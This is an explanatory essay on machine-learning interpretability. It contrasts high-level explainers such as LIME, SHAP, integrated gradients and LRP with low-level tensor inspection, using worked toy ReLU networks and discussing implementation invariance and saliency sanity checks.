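# High-level explanations of a prediction and low-level inspection of tensors in interpretability tools

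## A trained model as a function and as a graph of tensors

Interpretability research in machine learning tries to find out what a trained model has learned and why it produces the outputs it does. These questions arise because developers of neural networks write a training procedure, not the rules that the finished model follows. The procedure adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) starts from the point that developers almost never understand the mechanisms that training produces.

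A high-level interpretability tool, or explainer, takes a whole model and one input, such as a photograph, and reports which parts of the input the prediction depended on. It can often treat the model as a function from input to output. Low-level inspection shows the numbers at a chosen step of the model's calculation, and some tools also let the user change them. This requires the model to be laid out as a graph of operations.

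### The model as a function

After training, the weights stay fixed, so the model is a function that gives the same output for the same input. Chatbots usually pick their next word partly at random, but the input still determines the scores they pick from. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) represents a network as a function F that takes a list of n numbers and returns a number between 0 and 1. For an image classifier, the list holds the pixel values and the output is the score for one label.

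*A Tour of TensorFlow* (Goldsborough, 2016) works through a small model that reads handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so the input is a list of 784 grey values. The model multiplies these by its weights and adds a constant for each digit, which gives ten raw scores called logits, one per digit. A logit can be any number, including a negative one, and the ten logits need not add up to a fixed total. The softmax operation then turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, three logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

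Someone who can only send inputs and see outputs has black-box access to the model. They can still learn a good deal by altering an input, running the model again and comparing the outputs. But viewing the model only as a function leaves out how it computes ten scores from 784 grey values.

### The same model as a graph

A computation graph shows the steps by which a model turns its input into an output. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015) describes the graphs used in Google's machine-learning software. Each node represents an operation, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication, and the edges carry the result of one operation to the next. The values carried along the edges are tensors, which here means arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. A single number is a tensor with no dimensions, a list has one and a table has two. Fifty digit images, each flattened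 into its 784 values, make a tensor of shape 50 × 784.

The digit model has a 784 × 10 table of weights and ten constants. TensorFlow keeps these 7,850 numbers from one run to the next, but most other tensors exist only for a single run. Those that the model computes while processing a particular input are its activations. A user can read the weights without giving the model any input, but can read activations only for a particular input.

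Running the graph from input to output is a forward pass. For each node, TensorFlow counts the earlier nodes it depends on that have not finished. A node can run when its count reaches zero, and when it finishes, the counts of the nodes that depend on it go down by one. Abadi and colleagues also let the user retrieve the tensor on any edge of the graph or replace it with one the user supplies. TensorFlow therefore supported basic low-level inspection from its first release.

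The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns all others into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Networks need an operation like this between their layers because any stack of multiplications and additions is otherwise equivalent to one multiplication and one addition. The model could then represent only straight-line relations between input and output.

### Two networks that compute one function

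Two very small networks show how far apart the two descriptions can be. Both take two inputs, x1 and x2, and give one output.

Network A: y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

Network B: y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

Suppose that both inputs are zero or more. In Network A, the first two terms are then x1 and x2. If their sum is 1 or less, the third term is zero and the output is x1 + x2. If the sum is above 1, the third term subtracts the excess, which leaves 1. In Network B, a sum of 1 or less makes the bracket zero or positive, so the output is 1 − (1 − x1 − x2), or x1 + x2. A sum above 1 makes the bracket negative, so ReLU returns zero and the output is 1. Both networks therefore compute min(x1 + x2, 1).

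The outputs of the ReLU nodes are the networks' hidden values, meaning the activations between input and output. Network A has three hidden values and Network B has one.

| Input (x1, x2) | A: ReLU(x1) | A: ReLU(x2) | A: ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | A: output | B: ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
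| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two networks give the same output in every row, but their hidden values differ. At (1, 1), all three of A's hidden values are 1, while B's only hidden value is 0. A's third hidden value measures how far the sum exceeds 1, and B's measures how far the sum falls short of 1. A user who can only test non-negative inputs cannot tell which network is behind the interface, however many they try. A user who reads the activations can tell immediately, and so, usually, can one who tries an ablation (overwriting an activation with a neutral value such as zero).

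Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, even if their implementations differ. A and B meet that definition only if negative inputs are excluded. At (−1, 0), Network A gives 0 and Network B gives −1. Functionally equivalent networks can also arise outside toy examples. The same paper points out that a network with more freedom than it needs may have two sets of weights that produce the same function, and training can end at either of them depending on, for instance, the random initial values.

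### Gradients

For each input, the gradient gives the rate at which an output changes when that input changes very slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, and many explanation methods use them to score inputs.

Software computes gradients from the graph using the chain rule, which multiplies the slopes of successive operations along a path and adds the products if there are several paths. To do this, TensorFlow finds the path from the input to the output of interest, then goes back along it, adding a node to the graph for each operation. The gradients are therefore tensors like any others in the graph.

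At the input (0.25, 0.5), both networks output 0.75. In Network B, the output has slope −1 with respect to the hidden value, and the hidden value has slope −1 with respect to x1, so the output's slope with respect to x1 is (−1) × (−1) = 1. In Network A, x1 affects the output along two paths. The path through the first ReLU has slope 1. The path through the third has slope 0 because that ReLU's input is negative, so its output stays at 0 when x1 changes slightly. The two slopes add to 1, the same as in Network B.

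At (1, 1), the slope for x1 is 0 in both networks, but for different reasons. In Network B, the single path has a slope of 0 because the input to its ReLU is −1. In Network A, the two paths have slopes of 1 and −1, which cancel.

Sundararajan and colleagues mean this agreement when they observe that gradients do not depend on a network's implementation. There is a small exception at corners, such as where x1 + x2 is exactly 1. The function has no single slope there, so software has to pick one. If it treats the slope of ReLU at zero as zero, then at (1, 0) it will report a slope for x1 of 1 in Network A and 0 in Network B.

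An input can also matter when its slope is zero. At (1, 1) the output has saturated, meaning it has reached its cap, so changing either input slightly has no effect. Setting either one to zero has no effect either, but setting both to zero lowers the output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network with the same properties as Network B to show that gradients and one-at-a-time changes can both miss inputs that matter.

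### The size of a real graph

A drawing of Network B needs only a handful of nodes, but the graphs of real models were far larger even a decade ago. In their white paper of November 2015, Abadi and colleagues reported that the graph for training a model similar to Inception, Google's image classifier of the time, had over 36,000 nodes, and that the graphs for some recurrent language networks had more than 15,000. Inception sorted images of 224 × 224 pixels into 1,000 labels. It had 13.6 million weights and other learned parameters, and needed two billion multiply-and-add steps for a single image. These figures are small by later standards. By mid-2024, researchers were extracting interpretable features from models with billions of parameters, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

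The node count measures operations, not neurons or weights. One node may multiply two enormous tables, while many others do housekeeping. A single array of weights comes with separate nodes that produce its starting value and assign that value to it, and often with another that logs it. The training graph also contains the gradient nodes. Even so, Abadi and colleagues write that it was hard to assemble and debug all of Inception's operations into the right structure. One remedy they list is a simple form of low-level inspection, in which they ran the same piece of the network in the old and new software and compared the numbers.

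Drawing the whole graph does not help much. The usual layout programs produced a cluttered picture even for TensorFlow's beginner example, a linear model with one table of weights. Google's answer was TensorBoard, a visual companion to TensorFlow (and later the host of explAIner, a system that brings high-level and low-level tools together). Wongsuphasawat, Smilkov and colleagues, in *Visualizing Dataflow Graphs of Deep Learning Models in TensorFlow*, explain how it makes the graph legible:

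- It takes constants and logging nodes out of the main picture. Each of these connects to only one other node, so removing them breaks no path between the rest.
- It groups the remaining nodes into blocks by their names. Programmers can give nodes names that work like folders on a disk, and everything in one folder becomes one block, often a whole layer. A click opens the block again.
- It merges all the edges between two blocks into one.
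- It moves nodes that connect to nearly everything, such as those for gradients and for saving the model, off to the side.

The resulting diagram is much closer to what an engineer would sketch on a whiteboard. One user at Google valued it for checking that layers of functions and configuration files had produced the intended model. Another used it to find the name of a tensor to examine further. But the blocks follow the programmers' labels, and Wongsuphasawat and colleagues found that many users kept renaming nodes until the diagram matched their own idea of the model. This makes the graph good documentation, but not evidence of what the model learned in training. A collapsed graph shows operations and doesn't explain any particular prediction. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2022), who were working on ways to simplify such graphs, judged that TensorBoard and similar tools were still cluttered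 and slow on large ones.

### Two research traditions

Research on explaining predictions and research on model internals developed largely in separate communities. Explainable AI (XAI) focused mostly on single predictions. Sharkey and colleagues summarize the question behind much of this work as "Why did my model make this particular decision?" The best-known methods, such as LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, answer it by scoring the parts of an input. Mechanistic interpretability focused on what neurons, layers and other components do and how they combine. Barez and colleagues trace the practice to studies of small networks in the 1980s and early 1990s, and describe how scattered groups in language processing and computer vision later converged under the one term. A glossary in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) makes a similar distinction, with XAI explanations coming from estimates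 of variable importance or from a separate, simpler model that imitates the original. The boundary is loose in practice, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives the example of probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read a property from a model's activations. Probing predates mechanistic interpretability, but many now count it as part of the field. Sharkey and colleagues define mechanistic work by its interest in how a model solves a whole class of problems, so someone who reads one activation for one input is looking inside the model without addressing that broader question.

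## What makes an explanation high-level or low-level

*explAiner* (Spinner, Schlegel and colleagues, 2019) defines an explainer's abstraction as its model coverage. Abstraction is high if the explainer considers the full model and low if it considers only parts of it. For example, a heat map over a photograph has high abstraction because it explains a prediction of the whole model, whereas a histogram of one layer's weights has low abstraction because it describes only that layer.

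### Coverage and three other axes

Spinner and colleagues classify 21 methods by abstraction and other properties. They record whether each method is local, meaning it considers one input or a sample of the data, or global, meaning it considers all possible inputs and outputs. They also record whether the method depends on data, a particular type of model, or a domain such as images or text.

The table below gives their classification of five methods. It adds a column on access, which follows from what each method has to read.

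| Method | Abstraction | Local or global | Depends on | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | high | local | data | black-box |
| Saliency maps | high | local | data, model, domain | white-box |
| Concept activation vectors | low and high | local | data, model, domain | white-box |
| Histograms of a tensor over time | low | – | model | white-box |
| Dead-weight check | low | global | model | white-box |

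LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs for altered copies of one input. Concept activation vectors relate a human concept, such as stripes, to a layer's activations. They count as both low-level and high-level because a user can apply them to individual layers or to all of them. The dead-weight check looks for weights that have effectively stopped contributing to the calculation. A histogram of weights uses no input, so the local–global distinction hardly applies to it.

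High abstraction and locality are easy to confuse because every method with purely high abstraction in this classification is also local, but a high-level explanation can be global too. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, discuss simple models that imitate a black box. A decision tree that imitates a network on all its inputs would cover both the full model and the full data. They also use "global" in a more demanding sense, for a model whose whole logic a person can follow. Spinner and colleagues classify a dead-weight check as global, but it falls far short of that standard.

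A method can also depend on the model without using its internals. Spinner and colleagues mark occlusion as dependent on the model, but anyone who can send images and see scores can cover patches of an image and record how far the score falls.

The definition's one weak spot is the phrase "full model". TensorBoard's graph view draws every block of a network, yet Spinner and colleagues give it low abstraction, so coverage can't just mean the number of nodes shown. A high-level explanation is better read as one that describes the model as a single unit, such as "this prediction depended on these pixels", while a low-level one describes individual nodes, however many it shows.

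### What a model does and how it does it

*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) separates what a model has learned to do from how it does it. The "what" consists of properties of the function from input to output. For example, a classifier may give the same answer when the image is rotated. The "how" is the internal mechanism that produces those properties.

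High-level explainers mostly address the first question. Low-level inspection provides evidence on the second, but raw numbers alone are not an answer. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes an example called the straightforward explanation, which is a complete trace of the calculation for one input. For Network B at (1, 1), the trace is short: 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, ReLU turns −1 into 0, and 1 − 0 = 1. This trace formally proves that the network returns 1 for this input, and a similar proof exists for every network and input. For Inception, the trace would have billions of steps. Few people would learn anything from it, because it is so long and leaves out the features and concepts that the network learned.

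*An Empirical Study on Low- and High-Level Explanations of Deep Learning Misbehaviours*, by Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, uses the terms differently. It calls explanations low-level if they point to raw parts of the input, such as pixels or words, and high-level if they use features that experts have defined, such as how bold a handwritten digit is. This distinction does not depend on how much of the model an explanation covers. LIME and integrated gradients are low-level by this definition, although Spinner and colleagues rate both as high in abstraction.

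The difference in vocabulary matters to users. Zohdinasab and colleagues found that the two kinds of explanation grouped the same misclassified inputs differently, and that the software experts they surveyed considered none of the explanations useful in 28% of cases. But these results are not a comparison between explaining a whole prediction and inspecting tensors.

### Three methods that read internals to explain the whole model

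Saliency methods use values inside the network to score the parts of an input, usually the pixels of an image. They are still high-level under the coverage definition because they explain the final prediction.

Gradient saliency uses the gradient of one label's score with respect to each pixel. Software computes all of these gradients in a single backward pass and displays them as a heat map. The calculation at each ReLU depends on whether the node was on or off for this input.

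The weakness of this method is saturation, which gives both inputs a slope of 0 at (1, 1) in Networks A and B. Sundararajan and colleagues turn this objection into an axiom called sensitivity, which compares an input with a baseline, a neutral input such as a black image. If the two differ in one feature and give different predictions, that feature must get a nonzero score. Their counterexample is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), a one-variable relative of Network B. Moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is 0. Fong and Vedaldi add that the gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, so the map is the same for every image.

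Integrated gradients deals with saturation by collecting slopes along the whole way from the baseline to the input. For an input x and a baseline x′, the score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average slope along the straight line between the two points. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), the sum of the inputs reaches the cap of 1 halfway along. The slope for x1 is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying by the change in x1, which is 1, gives a score of 1/2. The score for x2 is also 1/2. The two scores add up to the full rise in output, from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the scores add up to the change in output in general, a property they call completeness. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum, and they found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations are usually enough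 to come within 5% of the integral.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* describes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the network without using slopes. The output value is the total relevance to distribute. Each node divides its relevance among the nodes that feed it, and this continues until the relevance reaches the inputs. In the simplest rule, the shares are proportional to what each of those nodes added to the sum computed at the node they feed. If the sum includes a bias (a learned constant), the bias absorbs a share too.

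This rule can produce very large scores when a node's sum is close to zero. One alternative treats positive and negative contributions separately, with weights α and β, where α + β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions receive relevance.

At (1, 1), this positive-contributions rule has the following effect:

- In Network A, the output is 1 + 1 − 1. The two positive terms come from ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2), so each gets half of the relevance and passes it straight to its input. Both inputs score 1/2.
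- In Network B, the output is 1 − 0. The hidden value is 0 and contributes nothing, so the constant 1 absorbs all of the relevance. Both inputs score 0.

| Method at (1, 1) | Network A: x1, x2 | Network B: x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| LRP, simplest rule | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |

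The last row gives different results for A and B, even though they are the same function for all inputs of zero or more. Part of the gap comes from how the bias is treated. LRP also allows the user to return the bias's share to the node's inputs, and returning it in equal parts gives 1/2 and 1/2 in Network B as well. But the two networks match here only by coincidence. At (1, 0.5), the same procedure gives 2/3 and 1/3 in Network A but 1/2 and 1/2 in Network B.

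### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues' second axiom, implementation invariance, requires an attribution method to give identical scores for any two functionally equivalent networks. This rules out results like the one in the last row. Gradients meet this requirement, as does any method built only from them, such as integrated gradients. LIME also meets it, because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

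To show that LRP and DeepLIFT (the method that Shrikumar and colleagues proposed) violate the axiom, they use two networks that agree on every input, including negative ones:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The networks f and g differ only in whether they subtract 1 before or after the first ReLU. Both return 0 when x1 is below 1, and the order doesn't affect the output otherwise, so they always give the same output. Sundararajan and colleagues report that at the input (3, 1), LRP and DeepLIFT each give the inputs different scores in f and g, while integrated gradients gives them the same scores in both.

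They consider this a fault because attributing an output means assigning credit for it to the inputs, and that definition doesn't refer to the implementation. A user shouldn't get a different explanation just because training produced a different but equivalent set of weights. The axiom is still in use. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves that a new method, which follows causal links between inputs, satisfies it, and specifies that the comparison must hold the causal graph fixed and vary only the model.

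The case against implementation invariance is that users sometimes want to know about the implementation. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that without the axiom, scores may carry information about aspects such as the network's architecture. The paper gives this as a reason to impose the axiom, but someone studying mechanisms could want that information. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) describes two systems that answer every question in modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) correctly and with equal confidence. One stores a separate answer for each pair of numbers, and the other applies a single shared rule. Changing one stored answer need not affect any other, whereas changing the rule affects many answers at once. A method that obeys implementation invariance has to give both systems the same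 scores, so it can't reveal this difference.

A method that breaks the axiom doesn't necessarily reveal the difference in a useful way. The zeros for Network B do reflect its mechanism, because its output at (1, 1) comes from a constant and a ReLU that outputs zero. But a user who sees only the heat map would probably conclude, wrongly, that the inputs didn't matter. They also couldn't tell whether two heat maps differed because of the functions or their implementations. Reading the hidden values directly shows the mechanism much more clearly.

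A violation is therefore a fault if the scores are supposed to show how the output depends on the input. If they are supposed to describe the mechanism, the violation is permissible, but someone has to show that the scores track the mechanism. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes a similar dispute about attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on other words in its input. Jain and Wallace (2019) constructed very different attention patterns that left the predictions essentially unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what an explanation has to do.

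Two methods can obey the axiom and still give different scores. For the function min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns all the credit to x1, the smaller input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which adds the inputs one at a time and averages over every order, assigns 1/2 to each. Both methods depend only on the function, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result seems somewhat subjective.

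### The weight-randomization test

Implementation invariance requires an explanation to stay the same when the function does. A good explanation should also change when the model becomes very different. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and comparing the saliency maps for the same image before and after. If the maps look alike, they can't depend much on what the network learned.

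The main version of the test randomizes the network's layers one after another, from output to input. A second version randomizes a single layer and leaves the rest intact. The networks tested included Inception v3, randomized in 17 blocks, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. To compare maps, the test ranks the pixels by score, with and without their signs, and correlates the rankings. It also uses two measures of visual similarity, including the structural similarity index (SSIM).

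The results fell into three groups:

- The gradient and GradCAM, which highlights regions using the last convolutional layer, changed as the weights did and passed.
- Guided backpropagation and a combination of it with GradCAM hardly changed at all and failed. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back.
- Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave a split result. Their maps still looked like the original image after several blocks were random, but the correlation of the signed rankings fell to about zero almost immediately.

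The split arises because both methods multiply by the input. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero regardless of the weights, so the outline of a white digit on a black background stays visible even if the slopes are noise. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no model, produced images very similar to some saliency maps. They concluded that looking at a map is a poor way to judge whether it depends on the model.

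In a companion test, a network trained on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as positive evidence, even though the labels were unrelated to the digits' shapes.

Later work disputed how much the weight test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) broadly supported the original pattern, since every method that leaves gradients unmodified on the backward pass was sensitive to randomization.

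The most thorough criticism comes from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They began with a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation and LRP do badly under randomization, but when they blurred the highest-scoring patches of an image and measured the effect on the prediction, both clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. They offer two explanations:

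- The test rewards noise. SSIM contains a term for how two maps vary together, and for unrelated random maps this term is zero on average. A method that produced fresh noise every time would therefore get an excellent score while explaining nothing. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which flatters them.
- Randomizing from the top leaves much of the model in place. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, then no set of later layers can respond to it either, random or not. A faithful map should leave the lake blank in both cases, so the two maps will look somewhat alike.

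Binder and colleagues accept that a good explanation should depend on the weights, but they object to using a test of that dependence to rank methods. I think the noise argument alone establishes their objection.

The test remains common, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity. Researchers have also adjusted the test in response to the criticism. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies it to two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, on 565 images, and deliberately leaves out SSIM. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) randomizes every weight at once, which avoids the problem of intact early layers. On 100 images, the regions its method selected before and after randomization overlapped by only 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1.

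*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports the opposite outcome for SplitLRP, a variant of LRP. It randomized the last three feed-forward layers of an image classifier and found a rank correlation of about 1.00 between the original maps and the new ones. Some similarity is expected because the earlier layers were intact, but a correlation this high suggests that the maps depend very little on the randomized layers.

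Summaries of the 2018 results can omit important detail. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists integrated gradients as passing without qualification, although Adebayo and colleagues reported mixed results for the method. The paper leaves the entries for LIME blank.

### High-level does not mean black-box

The test also applies to explainers that never look inside the model. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) used it on a black-box method for image models. Shuffling the weights of successive layers produced maps whose correlations with the originals stayed between −0.24 and 0.30. Shuffling a single layer sometimes changed the maps far less, with a correlation of 0.92 in one case. In *Playing the network backward*, LIME's map became blank when ResNet-50 was fully randomized, because the model's output no longer depended on the image regions that LIME switches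 on and off.

Guided backpropagation, by contrast, uses the network's internals but still produced nearly the same map for trained and random weights. White-box access is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to reflect the model.

The term "black box" adds to the confusion because it can describe either the model or the user's access to it. Fong and Vedaldi call their method model-agnostic and the classifier a black box, but they use gradients, computed over 300 rounds, to search for the smallest region whose deletion lowers the score. Computing those gradients with ordinary software requires white-box access.

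Gradients are a borderline case, because someone who can see the model's exact output scores can estimate them from outside by changing one input slightly and running the model again. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, this takes 150,528 extra runs, whereas a single backward pass computes the whole gradient. White-box access makes gradient saliency practical, but the saliency scores depend only on the function the model computes. LRP scores cannot be estimated this way, because Networks A and B behave identically on non-negative inputs and still receive different LRP scores.

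LIME, gradient saliency and LRP are all high-level, even though they need different kinds of access to the model. LIME and LRP can both produce a heat map over the same image, but an outside auditor who can only query the model can run LIME and not LRP. Low-level inspection always requires white-box access because it examines the tensors themselves.

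## Explaining one prediction from inputs and outputs

LIME, Shapley values and occlusion are standard ways to explain a prediction without access to the model's internals. They all alter parts of an input, run the model on the altered copies and turn the outputs into a score for each part. They differ in which copies they use and how they combine the outputs.

Networks A and B both return min(x1 + x2, 1) for inputs of zero or more. The input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. Every query must include a value for x1, so removing x1 means setting it to a baseline value, here 0. With two inputs, there are only four combinations to try. The output is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

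### LIME

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It imitates the model near one input with a simpler model that a person can read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the following procedure:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognize. For text these are words, and for images they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A list of ones and zeros, called a mask, records which parts are present.
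2. Perturb the input by drawing random masks. Words marked 0 disappear from the text, and superpixels marked 0 turn grey.
3. Query the model with each altered copy and record its output.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original. The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the original x and the copy z, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
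5. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the masks, using at most K parts. Its coefficients are the scores.

The linear model g is the one that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the original model and z′ is the mask that produced the copy z. L is the sum of g's squared errors, with more weight on errors near the original input. Ω penalizes complexity, and in this version it rules out any g with more than K parts.

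Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the top-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class, a skew that was not visible from the accuracy figure.

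"Why Should I Trust You?" describes two limits of LIME. Switching superpixels on and off can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned images as "retro", because the tone belongs to the whole image. And if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no linear model that fits it well. LIME can at least measure how well the linear model g fits the queried copies of the input and report this to the user.

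Fitting the four points for Networks A and B with equal weights gives

g = 1/4 + z1/2 + z2/2

where z1 and z2 are 1 if the query keeps that input and 0 if it replaces it. The coefficient for x1 is the average output with x1 present, which is 1, minus the average without it, which is 1/2. This line is off by 1/4 at every point. It predicts 1.25 at (1, 1), the input it is supposed to explain, where the model returns 1.

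Closeness weights change the scores. With ordinary distance, the formula in step 4 gives the original input a weight of 1, a copy with one input replaced a weight of w, and the copy with both replaced a weight of w². Each score is then w/(1 + w). With σ = 1, w is about 0.37 and each score is about 0.27. A very large σ brings the scores back to 1/2, while a very small one brings them close to 0. The choice of σ therefore determines whether x1 looks important. Random sampling adds more variation, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty.

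### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To explain a prediction, the members are the parts of the input and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for the full input and its output for the baseline. The score of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all parts, and the sum covers every subset S that doesn't contain i. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the parts in which exactly the parts in S come before i. f(S) is the output when only the parts in S are present, so the second bracket is the effect of adding i to S. The score is therefore the average effect of adding i over all orderings. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) writes the score this way.

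At (1, 1), x1 and x2 can be added in two orders. In each order, the first input raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 1/2.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, consider all explanations that consist of a constant plus one score for each part present. They show that Shapley values are the only such scores with three properties:

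- Local accuracy: the constant and the scores add up to the model's output for the input.
- Missingness: a part that is absent from the input scores 0.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before, whatever other parts are present, its score doesn't fall.

The LIME fit above fails local accuracy because its terms sum to 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.25, which differs from the model's output. Lundberg and Lee trace failures like this to LIME's weights, which its designers chose by rule of thumb.

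KernelSHAP keeps LIME's regression but changes the weights so that the result is the Shapley values. For M parts, a mask with k of them present gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts out of M. With four parts, each mask that keeps one or three parts has weight 1/4, and each mask that keeps two has weight 1/8. The masks with no parts or all parts get infinite weight, which forces the line to match the model exactly at both ends. LIME, by contrast, gives the lowest weight to copies far from the original input.

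In the example, the infinite weights set the constant to 0 and make the two scores add up to 1. An even split then gives the smallest error at the other two points, so the scores are again 1/2 each. The line is now exact at (0, 0) and (1, 1), but predicts 1/2 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the model returns 1.

The equally weighted fit and the Shapley values agree here only because there are two inputs. For min(x1 + x2 + x3, 1) at (1, 1, 1), the Shapley values are 1/3 each, but the equally weighted fit gives each input a weight of 1/4, with a constant of 1/2.

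### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one part of the input at a time and records how much the output falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. They wanted to know whether the classifier recognized the object or relied on its surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball".

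They also recorded how strongly a late layer responded at each position, which requires white-box access. The two kinds of result sometimes differed. In one photograph, the layer's most active feature responded to people's faces, but the prediction depended on a dog. In another, the most active feature responded to text on a car, but the prediction was most sensitive to a wheel. A feature's strong activation is therefore weak evidence that the prediction depends on that feature.

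At (1, 1), replacing either input with 0 leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both a score of 0.

### Three answers about one prediction

| Method at (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) | x1 | x2 | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | The fall in output when this input alone is replaced |
| Shapley values (and KernelSHAP) | 1/2 | 1/2 | This input's share of the rise from baseline to full input |
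| Equally weighted linear fit, constant 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | The slope of the line closest to all four outputs |

All of these scores are correct. Either input alone is enough to reach the cap, so the output falls only if both are removed. Occlusion shows that neither input is necessary while the other is present, and Shapley values divide the rise in output between them. The linear fit describes how the output tends to change across all four masks.

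The scores show how the output depends on the input under one set of replacements. If the baseline is (0.5, 0.5) instead, every query returns 1 and all three methods give scores of 0, so an explanation that leaves out the baseline is incomplete.

### The mechanism stays unknown

These methods use only outputs, so every score in the table is the same for Networks A and B, even though their hidden values differ. To repair a faulty computation, a developer needs to know where it happens, and can't learn that from these scores.

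But many users don't need to know the mechanism. Someone refused a loan may want to know whether the decision depended on their postcode, which is a question about inputs and outputs. Query-only methods can also help researchers who do want the mechanism. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) treats finding the combinations of inputs that matter as a step before finding out how the model computes with them. The objection is decisive only against claims that such scores describe the model's internal reasoning.

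### Unnatural inputs

Masked inputs, such as photographs with grey squares or reviews missing every third word, often look unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's outputs on them may therefore be weak evidence of how it processes real inputs.

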